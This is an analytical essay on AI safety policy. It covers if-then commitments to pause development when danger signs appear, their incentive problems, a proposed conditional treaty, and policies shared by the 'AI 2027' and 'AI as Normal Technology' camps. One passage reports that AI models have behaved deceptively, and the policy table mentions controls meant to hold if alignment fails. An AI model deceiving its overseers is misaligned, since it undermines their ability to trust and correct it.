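At 60%, Ben loses an average of 6 by making the promise, far more than he would lose under the licensing law. Ada gains so much from the deal that she could still win him over by adding a concession worth more than 4 to him. So they could reach a deal without different beliefs, but those beliefs had kept Ben's expected loss from the promise small, and an accurate forecast increased it.

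Ben might also sign at 60% if the forecaster convinced him that the finding would mean enough danger for a pause to spare him at least 6.7 in expected harm. A forecast of the trigger should therefore come with a forecast of what would follow it. That may not be enough for someone like the median sceptic in the 2023 study, who would have been only slightly worried after such a finding.

Signing early has another advantage, because Ben will never again stand to lose so little by making the promise. But once evaluators report the finding, keeping his promise would mean the full loss of 10, so he has a strong incentive to break it. This is the usual commitment problem, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be more than 10 to deter him.

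Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks the system will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In the meantime, he suggests companies could add an escape clause to their promises for when a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it safer for a company to promise, but would release the company in a close race, when the protections might matter most.

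The parties must also agree whether the danger sign has appeared. Tests can miss an ability that users later discover, so Karnofsky suggests acting when an AI seems close to the threshold. Ben might then put the chance of having to pause at 15% instead of 5%. His expected loss would rise to 1.5, which is still less than he would lose under the licensing law.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing such a promise in 2020 might have chosen deceptive behaviour by an AI as a reason to pause. AI models have since behaved deceptively, or nearly so, and companies have carried on. This shows how easily people get used to signs that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the signs down and appoint an outside judge. It doesn't prove that companies would break such a promise, because nobody had signed one.

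*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend these promises to the most powerful countries. One reply objected that these countries would be racing toward the point of danger and hoping they could stop there. Shulman's reasons for opposing an early pause are a partial answer. He thinks extra months are worth much more once AI is close to automating its own research, because safety researchers can then do more with the time and the evidence will make governments more willing to act. But a country that waits until then has less time to react if the tests are wrong.

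### What two opposing camps agree on

People with very different forecasts can sometimes agree on policy without making a deal. Two widely read works from April 2025 gave opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* described AI automating its own research and rapidly becoming superintelligent, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicted gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet.

At a workshop in July 2025, several members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days trying to find strong disagreements about the near future and failed. But the *AI 2027* team's median dates for AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while the *AI as Normal Technology* team expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues,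 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, nevertheless lists several subjects on which both teams supported the same policies.

| Policy both camps support | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| Pay for research on aligning AI with human values, and develop controls that work even if it fails | Whether those controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| Keep AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on its own | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
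| Make developers disclose their safety measures, use independent auditors, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | No dispute mentioned |
| Build expertise in government to track AI | No dispute mentioned |
| Help useful AI products spread through the economy | No dispute mentioned |
| Watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly | Whether this would produce superintelligence |

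The authors think many of these measures make sense whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so neither camp had to accept the other's forecast to support them.

However, the researchers who signed the list all want to avoid a catastrophe, and none of them would lose a market or an election by signing it. None of the shared policies requires a company to slow down or a country to stop selling chips. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project in the other camp, rejects their advice not to prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

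An if-then commitment might suit that remaining dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In 2025 they could have accepted a promise to slow down in that event and expected to give up little. If they had, the two camps would now be arguing over whether the condition had been met, because by September 2026 Amodei was saying that the process had begun.
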